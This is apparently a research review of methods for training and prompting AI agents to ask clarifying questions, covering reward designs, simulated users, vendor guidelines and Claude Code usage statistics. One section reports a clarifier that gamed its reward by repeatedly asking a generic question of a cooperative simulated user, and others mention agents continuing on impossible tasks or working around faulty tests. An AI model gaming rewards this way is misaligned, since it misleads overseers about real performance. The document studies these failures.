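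A rival team retested the June information-gain reward on a different model. The reward did better than training on task results alone in five settings and worse in the other five. On τ²-bench's shop tasks, the model trained with it scored 18.0%, below the untrained model's 20.9%. The retest is not conclusive, given the rivalry and the change of model, but it suggests that the June gains depend on the set-up.

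CLEAT's comparisons require restarting a task many times from the same point with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but impractical with a real one.

### Paying for useful questions

HiL-Bench already lists the gaps in each task, so Elfeki and colleagues could reward a model directly for its questions. They gave it +0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added a reward equal to the share of gaps the model had asked about. They gave no reward for completing the task.

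For a task with four gaps, the rewards work out as follows:

| Questions asked | Reward for questions | Reward for coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four, all useful | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Five, of which three are useful | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| Twenty, of which four are useful | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These numbers implicitly set how much the user's time counts. A question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 to the reward plus 0.25 for coverage, for a total of 0.55, and a useless one subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. A user who got only one useful question in six would probably want a stricter setting, which a developer could create by raising the penalty.

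Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, separately on databases and software, using 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing in each. Recall, precision and the share of tasks passed all improved. Training on either domain alone also improved results on the other, though by less. They show these gains in a chart without giving the figures, and with 30 test tasks, one task changes the share passed by more than three percentage points.

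They conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve. The transfer is encouraging, but the model may simply have learned that there is always something to ask about in this setup. That would improve its results on both kinds of task, because they share a harness, a tool for asking and a simulated user, and every task has at least three gaps. Testing the model on tasks without gaps would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

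Sun and colleagues' method, PPP, puts a price on the user's effort instead. The name stands for productivity, proactivity and personalisation, and each has its own reward. The first is the score on the task. For the second, a simulated user sorts the agent's questions by how hard they are to answer:

- If the user could answer every question from what they already had in mind, the agent earns 0.05.
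- Each question the user cannot answer costs 0.1.
- Each question that would send the user off to do research, such as reading code, costs 0.5.

The third reward depends on how the user likes to be asked. The simulated users have 20 different preferences, such as when the agent may ask or what format it should use. An agent earns 0.05 for respecting the preference and is penalised for violating it. An agent that completes a task and respects the preference, but asks a question the user must read code to answer, gets 1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, little more than half of what it would have earned without the question.

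The table gives results for a 36-billion-parameter model on vague requests to find the parts of a program that need changing. "Considerate" is the share of runs in which the agent's behaviour required little effort from the user:

| Model | Task score | Considerate | Respected preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task score alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
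| Trained with PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

The extra rewards greatly improved how the agent treated the user but barely changed how well it did the task. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because GPT-5 had no training on these preferences. The trained model asked a question on every vague request, up from half, and seldom asked about precise ones. It also kept some of its skill on eight preferences it had never seen in training.

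### Prompts and separate checking agents

Most developers who build on a commercial model can't train it. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that they often can't use its internal probabilities either, because the provider hides them, or sample many replies, because users won't wait. These developers are left with prompts and the design of the harness.

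How much a prompt helps seems to depend on the model. Detailed instructions greatly improved GPT-5.5's results on HiL-Bench, whereas *ACCORD*'s instruction to consider uncertainty did not help consistently. Small models respond worst to prompting. The 7-billion-parameter model in the CIGAsk experiments asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones when a prompt let it choose whether to ask. In the CLEAT tests, no prompt raised the travel score above 29.3%, while training on task results alone raised it to 42.3%. All the training experiments here used models of 36 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how much the same training would add to a leading model with a good prompt.

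Another option is to have one agent look for missing information while another writes the code. *Ask or Assume* (2026) tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details missing from the requests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the pair resolved 69.4% of tasks, significantly more than a standard single agent. An agent working on a fix may overlook a gap that a second agent with no other task would catch. The second agent has to be capable, however. In the June experiments, the untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier was also separate from the agent, and it slightly worsened results on average.

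### Learning to please a simulated user

All these training methods use simulated users, which a model can learn to exploit. In early runs of the June method, the clarifier learned to ask "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" repeatedly. The cooperative simulated user revealed another part of its goal each time, so the questions received high rewards, although a real customer would soon have stopped answering.

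The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user that answered such questions with "No, that's all" and gave information only when asked something specific. HiL-Bench prevents the same trick by using a fixed list of answers, and discourages it by penalising repeated questions.

A simulated user can also be too unreliable to learn from. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user and checked eight of its replies, of which only one matched what the user was supposed to want. When the agent asked which expense the user meant, for example, the model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. Such answers teach the agent that asking doesn't help, and after this training it asked clarifying questions on only 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%. A 7-billion-parameter simulated user got all eight replies right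 and produced nearly the same results as GPT-4o.

Sun and colleagues tested their training with 33 programmers, who worked with one of three agents on each of 100 tasks. The programmers gave the PPP agent an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent resolved 71% of the problems, the untrained version 70% and GPT-5 85%. Since the PPP agent resolved about as many problems as the untrained version, its higher rating probably came from how it dealt with people. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought it asked about the right number in 79% of cases.

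But it also asked them more high-effort questions than either of the other agents, although such questions had been very rare in training. Some participants complained of generic questions, and of an agent that kept repeating itself when they didn't have the details it asked for. The participants were better informed than most users, because they could see the full description of the problem and a correct solution.

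### Whether learning to ask helps with impossible tasks

None of the main rewards gives an agent a reason to report that a task is impossible. Suppose a user clearly describes a payment they want to make, but the system has no payment tool. Under the June reward, the agent does best by staying silent because it already knows the goal. Under the HiL-Bench reward, no information is missing from the request, each question lowers the reward by 0.1, and correctly reporting that the task is impossible earns nothing. Training with these rewards would probably not change how often agents show false continuation.

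The measured results come from related problems. Suri and colleagues' test includes 198 "infeasible" requests, which would cause an error if the agent followed them literally, for instance because a value is invalid. With GPT-4o, their method raised coverage on these requests from 58.9% to 67.3%. Coverage measures whether the agent ended up making the right tool calls, so the gain is evidence more about repairing requests than about stopping. Their training data rewarded models for declining when that was correct, but overall accuracy does not show whether the models got better at declining.

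One of CLEAT's tests allows a more direct comparison because it separates requests with missing information from requests with false premises. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 48.4% when information was missing and from 57.2% to 61.3% when the premise was false. The best rival method reached 60.2% on false premises, and that 1.1-point gap is well within the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues kept two settings out of training, but this was not one of them, so the gain doesn't show that learning to ask about missing details carries over to false premises.

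Questions can still help an agent discover that a request is impossible. In a run with the June clarifier, a customer said that travel insurance was "already added but not showing" on a booking. The clarifier asked whether the booking included insurance, which prompted the agent to look. It found none, saw that the airline's rules forbade adding insurance after booking, and passed the case to a human. The question helped because the agent then checked the record and the rules. To teach agents to do this checking reliably, developers would need to include impossible tasks in training and reward accurate reports of the obstacle. They would also need to include enough possible tasks that agents can't score well by giving up early.

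## What developers tell agents to do and how agents behave in use

Developers also use written instructions to influence how often agents ask questions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and prompting guides for people who build products with them. Both companies want their models to ask when a wrong guess would cause serious problems and otherwise to proceed, so the model has to judge how serious the problems would be.

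### OpenAI's rules on guessing and asking

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. The rules and examples below come from the October 2025 version. Some may have changed, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update adjusted some default behaviour.

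In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which is the value-of-information rule in words. The assistant should first try to fill the gap from the conversation, files or the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task anyway and tell the user what information would improve the result. It should ask first only if a mistake would cost too much or the task is too unclear to attempt. Several examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

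| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Write a generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List those in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester | Ask which Rochester |
| The Giants' roster | Ask which of three teams the user means | Give the San Francisco roster without any evidence that the user meant it |
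| Translate Python code, replying only with JavaScript | Translate it, with a comment naming the assumed environment | Ask where the code will run |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess ibuprofen, or simply decline |

OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats the questions about Rochester and the Giants differently, though both are ambiguous. The rejected answer about the Giants never mentions the other teams, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would accept a guess that did. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new version's examples because their answers are too obvious to show a model what to do in hard cases.

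For tasks that involve real actions, OpenAI also requires a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and assistant about what the assistant may do, spend or change, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it plans to reserve, proposes a $4,000 budget, and asks for corrections. If it later finds it can't finish within the agreed scope, it must tell the user and get approval for a wider one.

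The advice on clarifying questions is a "guideline", which the context of a conversation can override without an explicit instruction. The rules on scope and side effects are "root" rules, which neither users nor developers can override. A company can therefore stop its assistant from asking trivial questions, but it can't remove the assistant's duty to stay within the agreed scope. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document.

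### How Anthropic wants Claude to read a request

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. By offering several words, Claude can handle the ambiguity without asking a question, much as the early search systems did by listing every answer.

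The prompting guides give more specific advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, offers developers two sample instructions with opposite effects. One tells Claude to infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear and to carry it out, using tools to find missing details. The other tells it to respond to unclear intent with information and recommendations, and to change files only when the user explicitly asks. If a user asks "Can you suggest some changes?", Claude might edit the code under the first instruction but would offer suggestions under the second. Anthropic doesn't recommend either one for every product.

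Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that on long tasks the model may stop to ask "Shall I apply this?" about a step the user has already requested. It suggests telling the model that the user isn't watching and "cannot answer questions mid-task", so it should proceed with reversible steps and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. According to Anthropic, the opening lines about the absent user produce much of the effect.

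The guide warns that this prompt can also make the model ask less about ambiguous requests, and advises developers to test for that, but gives no figures. The risk is real because the prompt tells the model that the user is unavailable, which is a reason to ask fewer clarifying questions as well as fewer requests for permission. When Pu and colleagues described the user as very busy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped some questions it needed as well as many it didn't. A developer whose users are in fact at their screens would give up useful answers to avoid needless requests for permission.

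A second, more selective sample instruction tells Claude to make routine decisions itself and check in only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. If a question comes up partway, Claude should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It should then state its assumption, or end with a question if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless.

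Both companies also address requests that the model can't fulfil. In its sample prompt for coding, Anthropic asks Claude to report an infeasible task or a faulty test instead of working around it. Under the Fable 5.1 guide, Claude should complete the rest of a partly blocked task and report exactly what it left out. OpenAI's 2025 rule is similar. This is good advice when the parts are independent, but following it literally in the shirt exchange could do harm. If the larger size has sold out, the agent would still return the old shirt, which the user might now prefer to keep.

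### Permission prompts and unattended runs

A written rule has little effect unless the product gives the agent a chance to follow it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can watch it work, redirect it or, according to Anthropic's documentation, step away entirely. By default it asks permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder it started in, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents. In plan mode it behaves more like a chatbot, so the user can discuss the work before it starts. With automatic approval, it takes many steps without asking permission but can still ask for clarification.

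Permission prompts and clarifying questions protect against different mistakes. A permission prompt appears when an action belongs to a listed type, such as editing a file, whether or not the agent is unsure. The user can then notice a wrong guess, but only if they can recognise it from the command on the screen.

Some products now have software decide which actions need a person's attention. In the Auto-review mode of Cursor, a programming tool, a classifier checks the agent's actions and gives the agent a reason when it objects to one, and the agent can often then choose a safer approach by itself. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user, and contrasts this with the roughly 40% of actions previously blocked for some business customers. The two figures aren't comparable, because one is a share of chats and the other is a share of actions. A low interruption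 rate also doesn't show that the agent understood the request. A classifier could correctly find that a return is within the agent's permissions even if the agent is returning the wrong shirt.

A prompt can conflict with the harness an agent runs in, as the example of payments shows. Anthropic's best-practices guide recommends telling Claude never to send money itself, even if someone has approved it, and instead to prepare a payment request for a person to release. But if the agent's only payment tool is one that waits for a person's approval, this instruction would stop Claude from calling it, and the person would never see the request. Anthropic suggests adding a separate tool that queues payments, or removing the ban and having a person approve each payment call. It also notes that a prompt can't enforce a rule, so a person should approve every call that can move money.

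A queue is useful in unattended runs generally. An agent that reaches an irreversible step at night can prepare it, finish the work that doesn't depend on it, and leave the decision for the morning.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The best public data on how agents ask questions in real use come from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted the agent more often as tasks became more complex, but its own stops increased faster and outnumbered interruptions on complex tasks.

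Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that complex tasks usually take more steps, so even an agent that asked at random intervals would ask more questions on them. Comparing tasks of similar length with and without missing information would give better evidence.

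The reasons for stopping were more varied than the word "clarification" suggests:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was for a vague or incomplete request. An agent can also offer a choice to learn what the user wants, but it may equally be handing back a technical decision it could have made.

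Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. The figures fit that conclusion, but part of the difference may reflect who keeps using the product, because people who reach 750 sessions are not typical of everyone who starts.

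The data come from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude sorted the stops and interruptions into categories. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. This matters for agents that depend on answers, because people are less involved in the work where Claude Code, at least, has most reason to ask.

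### Questions that never appear in the logs

Usage data show which questions an agent asked, but they don't show when it should have asked one and didn't. For example, if Claude guesses wrong and the user never notices, the session looks like a success.

In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. This is the nearest thing to a count of the times an agent should have asked a question but didn't. If that share was the same for new and experienced users, such interruptions happened in about 2–3% of turns. Some of them corrected errors that no question would have prevented. But the true rate of missed questions could be much higher, because the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Many users would have seen a wrong guess after the turn ended and corrected it in their next message, which doesn't count as an interruption.

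A developer could estimate it by looking for assumptions that users later reversed, or by asking a sample of users whether the finished work was what they wanted. Controlled tests are still necessary because their designers know what information was missing.

### Asking first or drafting first

Developers' advice supports two ways of handling an incomplete request. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests having Claude interview the user before the work starts, one question at a time, beginning with questions whose answers would change the program's basic structure. The Fable 5.1 guide leans towards drafting, with the assumptions stated so that the user can correct them.

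Suppose a programmer asks for a login page without saying whether customers will use a password or an existing Google account. If the agent can write the page in five minutes, drafting it is better than asking first, because the programmer can try the draft and discard it. Trying it may also help them form a preference, as with the running shoes in *ACCORD*.

If the agent will work for hours and build other features on the login system, a wrong guess could waste most of the run, even though the choice can still be reversed. A question is also easiest to answer at the start, while the programmer is still at the screen. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which strengthens the case for asking first.

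An agent that asks questions before starting work can't ask about gaps it hasn't found yet, as HiL-Bench's database tasks showed. A good compromise is for the agent to read the relevant files first, ask about whatever would change the structure of the work, and state its assumptions about the rest.

Even a quick, reversible draft isn't always worth having. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask a question before writing the Valentine's card because a generic card would barely advance the conversation. The user would have to read it and then still supply the memories and tone.

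When a task is irreversible, stating an assumption helps only if the user reads it before the agent acts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the agent offers to list the newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The list lets the user check the agent's choices first, and archiving makes a mistake recoverable. OpenAI's guideline on questions would not require this pause, because the user explicitly asked for the deletions, but its stronger rule on side effects does.

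An agent could draft the shirt return in the same way, by naming the blue shirt, its order number and the refund method, then waiting for approval. But the user might approve the draft without reading it closely. In OpenAI's London example, the proposed plan assumes non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget. The user had mentioned neither, and both are easy to miss in a list of six items. OpenAI warns that people who are asked to confirm too many trivial things could get used to approving everything. Asking "Do you mean the blue shirt or the white one?" is safer, because the user has to choose a shirt and can't just say yes. The agent can still present the refund method as an assumption.

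An agent could ask before every irreversible action without constantly interrupting the user. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The share would probably be higher outside software engineering.

### Whether memory removes the need to ask

An agent that remembers its user can fill some gaps without asking. OpenAI rejects an unprompted guess that "the Giants" means the San Francisco baseball team, but accepts the same answer if the assistant's memory shows that the user supports that team. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Model Spec adds a subsection on how the model should use memories and past conversations to work out what a person wants.

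Memory works best for stable facts and habits. A shopping agent's memory could include that the user wears a large and prefers refunds sent to a card. It is much less likely to show which of two shirts the user wants to return this week, unless they complained about one in an earlier chat. Past preferences can also mislead, such as when the user is buying a gift. A remembered preference is therefore still an assumption, good enough for a draft but worth confirming before an expensive order.

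Agents should also keep some remembered facts private. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a case covered by the new Model Spec. A user who has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and ChatGPT must leave the pregnancy out of the message. This complicates the advice to state assumptions, because an agent might use the pregnancy to choose a suitable restaurant but should explain that reasoning only to the user.

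Agents can also fail to use information they already have. The models in *PersonaCUABench* often asked about requirements that the user had already stated. An agent that overlooks details in the current request may also overlook what the user told it in earlier conversations.
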